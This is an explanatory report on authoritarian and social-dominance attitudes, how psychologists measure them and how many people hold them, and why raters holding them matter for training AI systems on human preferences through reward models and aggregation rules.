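# Authoritarianism, social dominance and which human values AI should serve

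## What are authoritarian and dominance-seeking preferences, and why do they matter for AI?

People with authoritarian or dominance-seeking preferences want others to obey, to follow convention, or to stay in a group that ranks below their own. Social psychologists have used questionnaires to study these preferences since the 1940s, at first to explain why fascism appeals to people. The preferences now also matter to AI researchers, because companies train AI systems partly on the judgments of ordinary people, who hold them to varying degrees.

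A hypothetical example shows how raters' preferences can shape a chatbot. A user asks a chatbot in training why so many families from an immigrant minority, which many locals dislike, live in the worst flats in town. The chatbot drafts two answers. The fair one describes rents, wages and landlords who turn the families away. The disparaging one calls the families dirty and idle and concludes that they live as they deserve. The company training the chatbot asks 100 paid raters which answer is better. Sixty choose the fair answer and 40 the disparaging one, so the company adjusts the chatbot to write more answers like the fair one. Raters from another town might have split 40 to 60, and the same procedure would then have made the chatbot write more disparaging answers.

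Some of the 40 may have chosen the disparaging answer because they found it livelier or believed it, and others because they hold one of the attitudes that psychologists measure.

### The attitudes

Right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) is a cluster of attitudes that combines submission to established authority, aggression against people whom that authority condemns, and conventionalism, a strong attachment to the traditional norms of one's society. *The Aggression-Submission-Conventionalism Scale* (Dunwoody and Funke, 2016) cites the psychologist Bob Altemeyer's definition, which counts harm to others as authoritarian aggression only if the aggressor believes that proper authority approves of it or that it helps to preserve that authority. For example, a commuter who never minded the buskers outside the station would show this kind of aggression if he wanted the police to be rough with them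 because the mayor had called them a menace. "Right-wing" refers here to the established order, whatever its politics, so a loyal Communist in a Communist country could score high on RWA.

*Social Dominance Orientation* (Pratto, Sidanius and colleagues, 1994) defines social dominance orientation (SDO) as how far a person wants their own group to dominate and be superior to other groups, and more generally whether they prefer relations between groups to be equal or hierarchical. A small example is a resident who objects to the building's cleaners using the front entrance, even though it inconveniences nobody, on the grounds that people like that should know their place. SDO is different from bossiness, because someone can love being in charge of a meeting and have no view about which groups should rank higher.

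Outgroup hostility is a wish that members of another group be worse off. It differs from favouring one's own group, which most people do and which need not involve ill will. A parent who raises money for the local school is favouring their own group, but one who votes against a new library for the next district, when someone else is paying and their own district loses nothing, wants the other district to go without. Suppose a person can choose between an outcome where their own group and another group each get 10, and one where their own group still gets 10 but the other gets 4. Someone who cares only about their own group has no reason to prefer either, while a hostile person prefers the second. A person high in SDO also prefers the second, but for the sake of the gap. Unlike the hostile person, they could be content if the lower group prospered, as long as the gap stayed wide.

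"Hostile preference" here means any desire for others to be harmed, punished or kept lower. Much of what the questionnaires cover is not hostile in this sense. One of the ten statements in Altemeyer's *A Shorter Version of the RWA Scale* is that old-fashioned values still show the best way to live, which need not express a wish to hurt anyone. Another calls for tough leaders who will silence troublemakers. In the same surveys, Altemeyer also asked people whether patriots would have a duty to help "stomp out the rot" once the authorities had condemned the dangerous elements in society. A high RWA score can therefore reflect a lot of hostile preference or only a little, depending on which statements the person agreed with.

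People who dislike one outgroup tend to dislike others too, which psychologists call generalised prejudice. Both RWA and SDO predict it, seemingly for different reasons. In *Right Wing Authoritarianism, Social Dominance Orientation and The Dimensions of Generalized Prejudice*, Duckitt and Sibley (2007) asked 212 psychology students in New Zealand how warmly they felt towards 24 often-disliked groups, among them drug dealers, atheists, obese people and feminists. The ratings formed three clusters, which the researchers labelled dangerous, derogated (meaning looked down on by others) and dissident. Only RWA was associated with coldness towards the dangerous groups, and only SDO with coldness towards the derogated ones. Both were associated with coldness towards dissidents, RWA much more strongly. Duckitt and Sibley explain this by arguing that RWA expresses a concern with threat and order,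 and SDO a concern with competition and rank. Ethnic minorities often attract both concerns, since many people see them as foreign to the majority's norms and also as low in status. If that is right, the disparaging answer about the flats should draw votes from raters high in either attitude, some of whom want order defended and some of whom want the families kept at the bottom.

### From the F-scale to SDO

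The measurements began with *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), a study by Theodor Adorno, Else Frenkel-Brunswik, Daniel Levinson and Nevitt Sanford at Berkeley. It is best known for the F-scale (F for fascism), a questionnaire meant to detect prejudice without naming any minority and to estimate how receptive a person was to fascist propaganda. Drawing on Freud, the researchers argued that harsh, domineering parents leave a child with conflicts that the adult resolves by clinging to the strong and despising the weak.

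The book was very influential, but its methods were poor. Every F-scale statement was worded so that agreement counted as authoritarian, so people who tend to agree with any statement got high scores. *The Measurement of Authoritarian Attitudes*, a 1956 report from the Educational Testing Service, suggested that this habit might explain the scale's correlations with xenophobia, rigidity and the rest better than the content of the statements did. According to Duckitt and Sibley, Altemeyer's later work showed that such flaws had somewhat inflated the link with prejudice, but that the link survived on better scales.

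The interviews were more flawed than the questionnaire. *The Authoritarian Personality, 50 Years Later* (Martin, 2001) describes how the researchers treated the top quarter of scorers as a distinct type of person and interpreted their words to fit. In nearly all the analyses, the coders either knew who had scored high or coded a whole interview at once, so that one impression affected all their judgements. One high scorer said that breaking a man-made law was all right if it hurt nobody. The researchers took this as evidence that high scorers rely on outside authority for their morals, when it suggests nearly the opposite. Mack, the interviewee they used as their main example of an authoritarian, disagreed with a statement that the country needed devoted leaders in whom people could put their faith. They decided that he had rejected the statement because it was too close to his own submissiveness.

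The dispute was also political. In *The strange death of the authoritarian personality*, Roiser and Willig (2002) recount that critics saw left-wing authoritarians as the greater danger, but that research in several countries then failed to find them. Roiser and Willig largely defend the original study, though other researchers have since reopened the question of whether left-wing authoritarians exist. In any case, by the 1960s Freud's influence in psychology was declining and fewer researchers were using the F-scale.

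Altemeyer revived the subject in 1981 with a narrower concept. He kept three of the Berkeley group's nine traits (submission, aggression and conventionalism) because people's answers to the statements measuring them rose and fell together. He also replaced Freud with social learning theory, which holds that people acquire attitudes largely by watching others and seeing what brings reward. His right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) scale became the standard instrument, though critics still dispute how cleanly its statements separate authoritarianism from the prejudice it is supposed to predict. Martin credits Altemeyer with some exemplary experiments but argues that he too, though to a lesser degree, developed a rich theory of what is wrong with authoritarians while showing little curiosity about everyone else.

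Pratto and colleagues added social dominance orientation (SDO) in 1994. They tested more than 70 statements and kept 14, half approving of inequality between groups and half of equality, so that a habit of agreeing could no longer produce a high score. They gave the scale to 1,952 students at Californian universities, in 13 samples. Scores correlated at about 0.55 on average with a measure of anti-Black racism (0 would mean no relation, 1 a perfect one) and negatively with empathy and altruism. More fundamentally, they described SDO as a normal human propensity that everyone has to some degree, shaped by both temperament and upbringing, whereas the Berkeley group had regarded authoritarianism as a sickness rooted in childhood. *The nature of social dominance orientation* (Ho, Sidanius and colleagues, 2015), which revised the scale, defines SDO as a preference for group-based hierarchy and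 inequality, whether or not one's own group is at the top.

This shift in view makes the problem harder for anyone training an AI system on human judgments. If dominance-seeking is a matter of degree, any large pool of raters will contain some of it, and a company can't remove it by excluding a few people with damaged personalities.

### How a machine learns what people prefer

Preference learning means training a system on human choices or ratings so that it predicts, and then pursues, what people prefer. Its appeal is that nobody has to write the goal down. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has done much to promote the idea, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that people can almost never specify their objectives completely and correctly. A machine that skillfully pursues a faulty objective is dangerous. Russell would rather have machines that start out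 uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behavior.

Chatbot developers usually use a reward model, a separate model fitted to human comparisons that gives any answer a numerical score. A common way to fit it assumes that the chance of a rater picking answer A over answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a chance of one half, and the chance approaches 1 as a rises further above b. In the case of the flats, 60 raters out of 100 chose the fair answer, which fits the formula if the fair answer scores about 0.41 higher than the disparaging one. If the split were reversed, the disparaging answer would score about 0.41 higher. The developers then train the chatbot by trial and error to write answers that score well. The reward model is useful because it can score answers that no rater has seen, but this also means that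 whatever it has learned from the raters affects scores well beyond the examples they judged.

The 100 raters disagreed, but the company still ended up with one set of scores. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into a single ranking or decision, and different rules can give different winners from the same opinions. Suppose 60 raters think the disparaging answer is slightly better, by one point on a ten-point scale, and 40 think the fair answer is much better, by four points. Majority rule selects the disparaging answer. Adding up the points selects the fair one, by 160 to 60. A rule that let members of the minority group veto insults against themselves would also select the fair answer, whatever the totals. Fitting one reward model to everybody's pooled comparisons is an aggregation rule too, even if nobody at the company thinks of it as one. It counts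 each comparison once and ignores how much the rater cared or whom the answer was about.

In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) point out that most technical work on alignment has considered one person and one machine. Hostile preferences are easy to overlook in that setup because it leaves out the person they are directed at.

### What "human values" takes for granted

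The stated aim of much of this work is to align AI with human values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides the task into a technical part, how to get values into a machine reliably, and a normative part, which values to put there. The slogan tends to hide the normative part because it assumes that human values are worth serving. It sounds safe because the obvious contrast is with a machine that has inhuman values, or none. But some human wants are directed against other people, such as wanting a minority to stay in the worst flats, and psychologists have measured wants of this kind for decades.

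Russell's proposal has the same gap, which he acknowledges. His first principle is that the machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible, and he lists the preferences of "evil individuals" among the open problems for decisions that affect more than one person. That phrase is perhaps too reassuring, because it suggests a few villains, whereas the SDO researchers found that people fall along a continuum.

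One response is to leave nasty preferences out of the count, which the political philosopher Robert Goodin called laundering them, but someone then has to decide which preferences are nasty. Gabriel asks whether the training data should exclude the behaviour of people who are manifestly unethical or unreasonable, and worries throughout about some people imposing their views on the rest. The history of the F-scale gives some support to that worry. Four able researchers tried to identify dangerous people, disliked the ones they found, and misread plain statements in their own transcripts. A company that screens its raters for authoritarianism could make the same mistake on a much larger scale.

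The slogan conflates three questions: what people want, what they would want on reflection, and what an AI system should do.

Psychologists can measure what people want, within the limits of their instruments. For example, they can find out how many raters prefer the disparaging answer and whether those raters score high on RWA, SDO or both.

Experiments can only partly show what people would want after reflection. Philosophers call what a person would want with full information and careful reasoning an informed preference. Researchers could tell the 40 raters what landlords in the town actually do and see how many change their choice. There is reason to expect some to do so, since Duckitt and Sibley report that RWA and SDO scores react strongly to the situation in which people answer, and they take this as a sign that the scales measure social attitudes more than fixed personality. But the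 scores could rise or fall, and no experiment establishes which conditions amount to good reflection and which to mere pressure. The hostility might also remain. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any end, including harm to others.

Measurements alone cannot settle what a system should do, because that is a moral question. Gabriel argues, from the old distinction between facts and values, that people's choices and beliefs are facts about them and that people can be mistaken, so a machine does not become ethical just by learning what they already choose. The psychologists do not claim otherwise, and Pratto and colleagues state in a footnote that their theory describes how ideologies of inequality work without judging whether those ideologies are true, fair or moral.

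The view that a system serving the public should do what most of the public wants is a serious one with a long democratic tradition. It is also a moral claim, so a majority vote doesn't settle the question by itself. Anyone who holds this view has to defend it for the town that voted 60 to 40 for the disparaging answer.

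## What do the questionnaires measure, and how well?

Psychologists measure right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) and social dominance orientation (SDO) by asking people how much they agree with statements about society and averaging their answers. The meaning of the average depends on the statements, so it helps to look at them before the statistics.

### The statements and the scoring

An RWA scale contains statements about submission, aggression and conventionalism. The survey reported in *The role of early intergroup experiences for identification with all humanity* used twelve such statements. One is that obedience and respect for authority are the most important values children should learn (submission), another is that a determined leader should crush evil (aggression), and a third is that turning away from tradition will prove a fatal mistake (conventionalism).

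Pollsters can ask fewer questions. PRRI, a US institute that polls on religion and politics, used only four statements in the 2025 survey behind *Inside the Authoritarian-Christian Nationalism Link*, and agreement is the authoritarian answer to all four. One is that the country will be destroyed unless it smashes the perversions eating away at its morals. Another is that the country will be great if people honour their forefathers, obey the authorities and get rid of the "rotten apples".

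*SDO7 Scale* (Ho, Sidanius and colleagues, 2015) is the revised SDO questionnaire, with 16 statements that people answer from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly favour). Eight are about whether some groups should hold others down (dominance), and eight are about opposition to making groups more equal (anti-egalitarianism). In each set, four statements favour hierarchy and four reject it. Researchers subtract the answers to the rejecting statements from 8, so that a high number always means high SDO, and then take the mean.

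Here is how a hypothetical retired postman might answer if he thinks no group is better than another but doesn't see why the government should make groups more equal.

| Type of statement | Example, paraphrased | His four answers | After reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance, favouring hierarchy | Certain groups have to be kept in their place | 2, 1, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 2, 1 |
| Dominance, rejecting hierarchy | No single group should dominate society | 6, 7, 6, 7 | 2, 1, 2, 1 |
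| Anti-egalitarianism, favouring hierarchy | It is unjust to try to make groups equal | 5, 6, 4, 5 | 5, 6, 4, 5 |
| Anti-egalitarianism, rejecting hierarchy | Every group should get an equal chance to succeed | 3, 4, 3, 4 | 5, 4, 5, 4 |

His dominance score is 1.5, his anti-egalitarianism score is 4.75, and his overall SDO is about 3.1. A neighbour whose answers all came to 3 after reverse scoring would have almost the same overall score but twice his dominance score.

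The even split of wordings fixes a fault in the older SDO scale, where every dominance statement favoured hierarchy and every equality statement rejected it. An apparent difference between the two attitudes could therefore have been only a difference in how people react to the two wordings. Ho and colleagues tested the new scale in seven American samples. In each, a statistical model that allowed for both the two attitudes and the two wordings fitted the answers better than a model with only one of these distinctions.

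The third instrument, the child-rearing scale, asks no political questions. People choose which of two good qualities matters more in a child, and their choices are supposed to show how much weight they give to authority over autonomy. PRRI's *One Leader Under God*, a report on a 2024 survey, uses four pairs: good manners or curiosity, respect for elders or independence, good behaviour or creativity, and obedience or self-reliance. Choosing the authoritarian quality scores −2 if the preference is strong and −1 if it is weaker, and choosing the other scores +2 or +1, so totals run from −8 (most authoritarian) to +8. If the postman strongly prefers manners and respect for elders, mildly prefers good behaviour, and mildly prefers self-reliance to obedience, he scores −2 − 2 − 1 + 1 = −4. PRRI would class him as authoritarian from his answers about children alone. The Pell Center (2026) used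 a longer version in May 2026, giving 2,034 registered US voters eight such choices, including whether a child should be loyal or open-minded.

### Do the answers hang together?

A scale is reliable to the extent that its scores reflect something steady in the person rather than chance. The usual estimate is Cronbach's alpha, which rises when people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. If a scale has k statements and the average correlation between pairs of statements is r, alpha is roughly kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). It normally falls between 0 and 1, and many researchers want at least 0.7.

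PRRI's four RWA statements have an alpha of 0.90, which by this formula means they correlate with each other at about 0.69 on average. The German twin study TwinLife also used four statements for each attitude, but *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) reports alphas of only 0.59 for RWA and 0.50 for SDO. These imply average correlations of about 0.26 and 0.20. PRRI's child-rearing scale has an alpha of 0.61, which is little better, and the same kind of scale has ranged from 0.59 to 0.67 in American election surveys since 1992.

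Chance reactions to individual statements tend to cancel out over a long scale, which is partly why short scales have lower alphas. Sixteen statements that correlated with one another at just 0.20 would still have an alpha of 0.80. In *Voters' Attributions of Psychopathic Traits to Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton*, 16-statement scales reached alphas of 0.95 for RWA and 0.97 for SDO.

Low reliability makes real relationships look weaker than they are. Chance variation in two measures multiplies the correlation between them by about the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With alphas of 0.59 and 0.50, the TwinLife scores would show a correlation of only about 0.54 even if RWA and SDO were perfectly correlated. Kandler and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with scores adjusted for measurement error. This kind of adjustment helps with averages over thousands of people,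 but much less with working out where one particular person stands.

PRRI's higher alpha doesn't show that its scale is much better than the other one. Alpha shows whether answers go together, while validity is whether the scale measures what it is meant to measure. A general knowledge quiz with four questions about French kings would probably have a higher alpha than one with a question each on history, chemistry, music and football, but it would be a worse test. PRRI's four statements have a similar problem. They all describe a nation that can be saved or made great by getting tough with bad elements or returning to old ways, in much the same fiery language, and people who can't stand that language will reject all four whatever they think about authority. The statements are also all worded in the same direction, a fault they share with the F-scale.

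The German scales include reversed statements, two out of four for RWA and one out of four for SDO. Kandler and colleagues accept the low alphas because so few statements had to cover such broad attitudes. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that the scales are valid.

Some people misread reversed statements. To avoid this, *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems*, a study by Norwegian researchers, reworded SDO7 so that every dominance statement favoured dominance and every equality statement favoured equality. The reworded scale had a respectable alpha of 0.85, but wording and content again varied together, as they had in the old scale.

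### What the scores predict

The better evidence for validity is that the scores predict what they should, above all prejudice. Duckitt and Sibley's distinction between prejudice against groups seen as dangerous (linked to RWA) and prejudice against derogated groups (linked to SDO) is consistent with the wider literature. In a 2026 review of research published from 2010 to 2024, Pratto and colleagues report that SDO correlates with prejudice in favour of dominant groups across many cultures, languages and measures of prejudice. The correlation is stronger among members of dominant groups than among subordinate ones.

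SDO also predicts how people feel about groups they have only just encountered, including groups that experimenters invent. Ho and colleagues take this as evidence that SDO is a general attitude to hierarchy and not just a collection of specific prejudices. They also tested whether it is simply a wish for one's own group to be on top, which would predict higher dominance scores among Black Americans who identified more strongly with their ethnic group. Those who identified more strongly scored lower. The correlation between identification and dominance was −0.21 among 762 Black respondents and −0.28 in a smaller, nationally representative sample. Earlier researchers found a positive correlation among Black students, but they used the older scale, which included statements that could be read as being about one's own group.

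The two halves of SDO7, dominance and anti-egalitarianism, predict somewhat different things. Ho and colleagues ran 40 tests with outcomes such as open racism, support for war and the belief that one group's gain is another's loss. Dominance was the stronger predictor in 28 of them and the weaker in one. Anti-egalitarianism was the stronger predictor in 24 of 37 tests with outcomes such as political conservatism and opposition to welfare or affirmative action, and the weaker in one. So most of what this report calls hostile preference seems to belong to the dominance half. But people high in anti-egalitarianism also reported less concern for others, even after the researchers allowed for their dominance scores.

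Both attitudes also correlate with hostility to democracy. Nilsson and Teymoori (2025), in *The Dark Side of Ideology*, surveyed 824 British adults about elections, censorship, political violence and denying some groups their rights. SDO correlated at 0.53 with an overall index of anti-democratic attitudes, authoritarian aggression at 0.44 and authoritarian submission at 0.34. SDO correlated most strongly with support for denying groups their rights (0.62) and least with support for political violence (0.19). Unwillingness to revise one's opinions in the light of evidence also predicted the index, about as well as SDO did (0.55).

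Some of these correlations are less impressive than they look, because the predictor and the outcome overlap. Agreeing that the country should silence troublemakers is already close to supporting censorship, so a correlation between the two is unsurprising. The child-rearing scale is useful here despite its low reliability, because manners and curiosity have no obvious connection with policy. PRRI asked in 2024 whether the government should round up everyone who is in the country illegally, even if that required camps guarded by the military. Among people high on RWA, 58% agreed, compared with 12% of those low on it. On the child-rearing scale, the figures were 48% and 22%. This gap is about half the size, but it can't be explained by overlap between the questions.

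There is less evidence about how people behave. Ho and colleagues cite earlier research in which SDO predicted what people studied at university and which jobs they sought and got, in particular whether those jobs tended to reinforce or reduce inequality between groups. Pratto and colleagues also report that people high in SDO tend to take roles that support hierarchy and to behave in ways that enforce it within organisations. These findings are stronger evidence than another questionnaire would be, because choosing a career takes more commitment than answering questions. But people become police officers or social workers for many reasons, including pay.

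Much of the evidence that sounds like behaviour is what people say about hypothetical situations. Ho and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a law against immigrant organisations and say whether they would help the police to hunt down the members. PRRI found in 2025 that 61% of Americans who thought patriots might have to resort to violence scored high or very high on RWA, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Almost none of the people who agreed will ever attack anyone, and the survey can't identify those who might.

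### Statements that make several claims at once

The statement about forefathers, authorities and rotten apples contains three claims. The postman might honour his forefathers, obey the law out of habit and not want to get rid of anybody. Agreeing would make him seem more hostile, and disagreeing less traditional, than he is. The pollster Patrick Murray (2020), who was new to Altemeyer's 20 questions, wondered whether they measured traditional values more than willingness to hand power to a strong leader.

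A defender of the scale can reply that the bundling is deliberate. RWA is defined as a combination of three attitudes, so a statement that appeals mainly to people with all three is an efficient way to find them. Altemeyer has also complained about researchers who shorten his scale as they please, and *A Shorter Version of the RWA Scale* offers his own substitute, with equal numbers of statements worded for and against authoritarianism. This balance deals with the habit of agreeing, but the statements can still be bundled.

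The case for separating the claims is that people answer them differently. *Detecting Authoritarianism Efficiently* (Heller, Decker and colleagues, 2020) tested a scale for German surveys with one simple statement for each component. In 2016 the average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.88 for making troublemakers feel that society doesn't want them, 3.16 for not questioning established conduct and 2.67 for leaving important decisions to leaders. Many of these Germans evidently wanted troublemakers punished without wanting to be told what to do themselves. In Nilsson and Teymoori's survey, aggression correlated more strongly than submission with denying groups their rights (0.46 against 0.23) and with support for political violence (0.30 against 0.11).

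Separate scores for the components of RWA can be moderately reliable. *Linking primary emotional traits to ideological attitudes and personal value types* used three statements per component and reported alphas of 0.74 for aggression, 0.73 for submission and 0.67 for conventionalism. The aggression score is the most relevant to hostile preferences, and a single RWA total hides it.

### Conservatism and religion

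A related complaint is that the scales label ordinary conservatism or piety as authoritarian. Heller and colleagues report that critics have found statements about religion, conservatism and even prejudice in a widely used German RWA scale. They add that the link between religion and authoritarianism may differ between countries and may be absent in some formerly socialist ones. If so, a scale that includes religious statements will count devout people as authoritarian even where the two are largely unrelated.

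Nilsson and Teymoori's figures suggest that the scores measure something more than conservatism. People further to the right had more anti-democratic attitudes on average (a correlation of 0.30). But when the researchers analyzed all their measures together, SDO and authoritarian aggression remained among the strongest predictors of those attitudes, while left-right position predicted almost nothing. The results for religion are mixed. After PRRI adjusted for politics, denomination and other factors in 2025, frequent church attendance had no significant link with RWA, but white evangelical and Black Protestants were still about three times as likely as people with no religion to score high.

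The criticism is stronger against the anti-egalitarian half of SDO7. The postman may have scored 4.75 because he dislikes high taxes or distrusts government programmes, and he might be delighted if poorer groups caught up without them. The scale cannot distinguish him from someone who wants those groups to stay poor.

### Comparing different groups of people

Comparing two groups' scores only makes sense if the same answer reflects the same attitude in both. According to PRRI, the political scientists Pérez and Hetherington argued in 2014 that the child-rearing scale doesn't meet this condition in the United States, because Black and white Americans understand the questions differently. For example, a mother might put obedience first because she fears that strangers will punish her son more harshly than other boys for talking back, rather than because she admires authority.

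In PRRI's 2024 results, whether Black Protestants or white evangelical Protestants scored higher on authoritarianism depended on the questionnaire. On the child-rearing scale, 57% of Black Protestants and 54% of white evangelicals scored high. On the RWA scale, 44% of Black Protestants and 64% of white evangelicals did.

Heller and colleagues give other reasons for caution about the child-rearing scale. They note that its format assumes the two qualities in each pair are opposites and equally attractive, though a child can be both polite and curious. They also cite doubts about whether it measures authoritarian aggression at all. Altemeyer, who created the rival scale, dismisses the child-rearing questions in *The April 2021 Morning Consult Eight Nation Survey*, on his website The Authoritarians, as having produced poor results "as usual".

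The problem can affect comparisons between age groups as well as ethnic groups. Heller and colleagues' three-statement scale worked the same way for men and women and across education levels, but not across age groups, so a gap in scores between old and young Germans may partly reflect differences in how they read the statements.

Comparing cultures is harder still. Chinese respondents scored higher than Westerners on the F-scale, and some scholars concluded that an authoritarian personality was part of the national character. Chien (2016), in *Beyond Authoritarian Personality*, argues that they mistook an ethical duty for a personality trait. In the Confucian tradition, children, pupils and subjects owe respect to parents, teachers and rulers, who owe kindness in return. Chien interviewed 18 people about parents, teachers and other authorities, and distinguishes those who obey out of fear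 or a desire for approval from those who have come to believe sincerely that they should, although both groups would get the same score on a Western scale.

Chien's point about obedience is convincing, but it largely doesn't apply to the aggressive part of authoritarianism. Someone can honour a teacher out of duty and still want the police to beat protesters. Statements about punishing outsiders may therefore be easier to compare across cultures than statements about respecting elders, although that needs testing too.

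### Authoritarians on the left, and rebels

RWA scales measure how much people want the established authorities to crush dissent, and aren't designed to identify people who want to crush those authorities. In 2022 Costello and colleagues published a left-wing authoritarianism scale that covers aggression against the rich and powerful, support for censoring offensive ideas, and intolerance of anyone who doesn't share progressive values.

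Nilsson and Teymoori agree that the left-wing authoritarianism scale captures something real, but object that support for violence and censorship is built into it. Using the scale to predict that support is therefore circular. The objection is fair, and it also applies to several RWA statements. The pollsters in the eight-nation survey tried 39 statements meant to measure left-wing authoritarianism, and Altemeyer dismissed the results as unrewarding in his report.

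Nilsson and Teymoori instead measured the components separately. They asked people how far words such as "evil" and "savage" described the rich and powerful, and whether they felt a desire to destroy things and disrupt order, which psychologists call need for chaos. Support for political violence correlated at 0.37 with contempt for the rich and 0.43 with need for chaos, compared with 0.19 for SDO. Some people with these attitudes want others harmed, and neither RWA nor SDO would reliably identify them, since someone who would like to see bankers ruined could easily score close to the minimum on SDO7.

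The scales also miss some rebels on the right. In *Authoritarianism today*, Dilling, Heller and colleagues (2026) point to the German protests against Covid rules, where people defied the government while showing the rigidity and resentment that researchers associate with authoritarians. They proposed adding belief in conspiracies and superstition to Altemeyer's three components, and tested this on 2,466 Germans. The enlarged model fitted the answers well, but two other versions fitted equally well, and the reliability of the overall score was modest at 0.67. They also explain the new component psychoanalytically, as a return to an infant's early bond with its mother. The survey shows that the answers cluster roughly as they expected, but that isn't evidence for the psychoanalytic explanation.

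### What a score is evidence of

A high score is good evidence that a person agrees with certain statements about society, and fair evidence that they will dislike certain groups and support harsh policies towards them. It is much weaker evidence of what they want to happen. Some of the statements express predictions or beliefs rather than wants, such as the prediction that the country will be destroyed unless it smashes perversion, or the belief that some groups are inferior. People with such beliefs usually have matching wants, but someone could think a group less capable and want it to have extra help for that reason.

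The answers also don't show how much a person wants something compared with the other things they want. Suppose two people strongly favour keeping certain groups in their place, and both circle 7, the highest answer. One would vote for higher taxes on himself to make it happen, while the other likes talking about it in the pub but wouldn't give up an evening for it. They get the same score because the scale stops at 7 and agreeing doesn't require them to give anything up.

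An aggregation rule that adds up how much people care needs this missing information. If the company with the 100 raters knew everyone's RWA and SDO scores, it could guess fairly well who preferred the disparaging answer about the immigrant families. It would still not know how many of the 40 wanted the families to stay in the worst flats, or what any of the 40 would give up to keep the families there. To find out, researchers have to offer people a choice between outcomes, one of which leaves another group worse off, and see whether anyone still picks that one when they have to give something up for it.

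## How many people hold these attitudes, and how many want others harmed?

RWA and SDO scores run from low to high without a natural break, so the share of people who count as authoritarian depends on the cutoff a pollster chooses. One American survey can yield figures of 54%, 35% or 13%. The share who want particular people hurt is smaller than any of these.

### One survey, three answers

In August and September 2025, PRRI asked American adults whether they agreed with its four RWA statements. The most popular was that the country needs a strong, determined leader who will crush evil, with 54% agreeing and 39% disagreeing. PRRI also combined each person's four answers into a score between 0 and 1 and sorted the scores into five groups. *Trump's Unprecedented Actions Deepen Asymmetric Divides* (2025), the main report on the survey, classes 13% of Americans as very high, 22% as high, 23%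 as mixed, 18% as low and 23% as very low. A journalist could use the same survey to report that over half of Americans want a leader who will crush evil, that about a third are authoritarian (counting high and very high scores), or that about one in eight is (counting only very high scores).

The "high" group starts at 0.60 and the "very high" group at 0.76, which are reasonable cutoffs, though others would be reasonable too. Suppose the four possible answers to each statement count as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Someone who mostly agrees with all four statements scores 0.67, which is high. To score very high, she would have to agree completely with at least two of them. If she mostly agrees with three, such as those about crushing evil, smashing perversions and throwing out the rotten apples, and mostly disagrees with the fourth, she scores 0.58 and counts as mixed.

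Comparisons over time are safer because the statements and the cutoffs stayed the same. In June 2024, PRRI found that 22% of Americans scored high and another 21% scored very high. By September 2025, the very high share had fallen to 13%, while the high share was still 22%. The share scoring high or very high fell from 67% to 56% among Republicans and from 28% to 18% among Democrats. In the 2025 survey, 23% of Republicans and 7% of Democrats scored very high.

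On the child-rearing scale, 41% of Americans scored high or very high, down from 57% in 2016. Most preferred good manners to curiosity in a child (56% to 42%) and respect for elders to independence (55% to 43%), but 62% chose self-reliance over obedience. The 41% is close to the 2024 figure, but the two scales identified partly different people, since only 56% of those who scored high on RWA also scored high on the child-rearing scale. The estimate therefore depends on how the scales are combined, with about 24% of Americans high on both and about 60% high on at least one.

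The Pell Center's May 2026 survey of registered voters is more useful for showing what high scorers want than for counting them. *Authoritarian Attitudes and Democratic Norms in America* (Sonder, 2026) divides the child-rearing scores into five equal bands and compares the voters in each. In the top band, 27% would support their party changing election rules mainly to make it harder for the other side to win, compared with 12% of all voters. But 66% of the top band would oppose it.

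*Survey results* (Woodard, 2026) compares American regions using other questions from the same survey. The Deep South had the strongest support for harsh enforcement of rules, and the Pacific coast some of the weakest. These figures are relative to the national average, so they show where the attitude is more common but not how common it is.

### Other countries

A high score can also mean little more than that someone is less egalitarian than their neighbours. For *Social Dominance in Context and in Individuals* (2013), Pratto, Çidam and colleagues gave a four-statement SDO scale to 2,130 adults in 20 countries, in 15 languages. People answered from 1 to 10, and the average was below the midpoint of 5.5 in every country, ranging from 2.34 in Bosnia-Herzegovina and Poland to 4.37 in Serbia. The average was 3.44 in the United States and 4.02 in Britain.

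Researchers often describe people as high scorers if they are one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) above the average. In the American sample, such a person would score 5.46, just short of the midpoint. The same is true in 17 of the other 19 samples. The exceptions are Switzerland, where the high scorer would be exactly at the midpoint, and Serbia. So when a psychologist writes that people high in SDO oppose aid to the poor, many of those people lean slightly against group dominance, though less than others do.

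Across the samples, people with higher scores were still less willing to protect minorities (a correlation of −0.48 after adjusting for measurement error) and to help the poor (−0.43). At least one person in every country scored above the midpoint, and one Serbian respondent scored the maximum of 10.

The country averages are less reliable. The researchers recruited between 50 and 199 people per sample through personal requests, acquaintances and the internet. The Belgian sample was 81% women, with a median age of 20. The averages therefore don't establish that Serbs are more dominance-seeking than Belgians. The finding that most people reject group dominance, at least when a researcher asks, is more reliable because it appeared in all 20 samples.

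Germany has much better samples. Researchers at Leipzig have surveyed the population every two years since 2002, and the 2024 wave included 2,504 people aged 16 to 92, according to Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Vereint im Ressentiment* (2024). But Dilling and colleagues report that the response rate in the 2022 wave was 41%, and people who refuse may differ from those who answer.

In Leipzig University's *Oliver Decker on the Leipzig Authoritarianism Study 2024* (2024), Decker, who leads the surveys, says xenophobia rose in both eastern and western Germany, after two decades of steady decline in the west. According to Leipzig University's *Leipzig Authoritarianism Study 2024 published* (2024), satisfaction with how German democracy works also fell over two years, from 53.5% to 29.7% in the east and from 58.8% to 46% in the west.

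People can be dissatisfied with democracy without wanting a strongman. When people wrote about democracy in their own words, their most common complaints were about parties and politicians and about having too few ways to take part, which is a wish for more say rather than for a leader to obey. In the 2016 German figures, people were also much keener on punishing troublemakers than on leaving decisions to leaders.

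### From crushing evil to hurting someone

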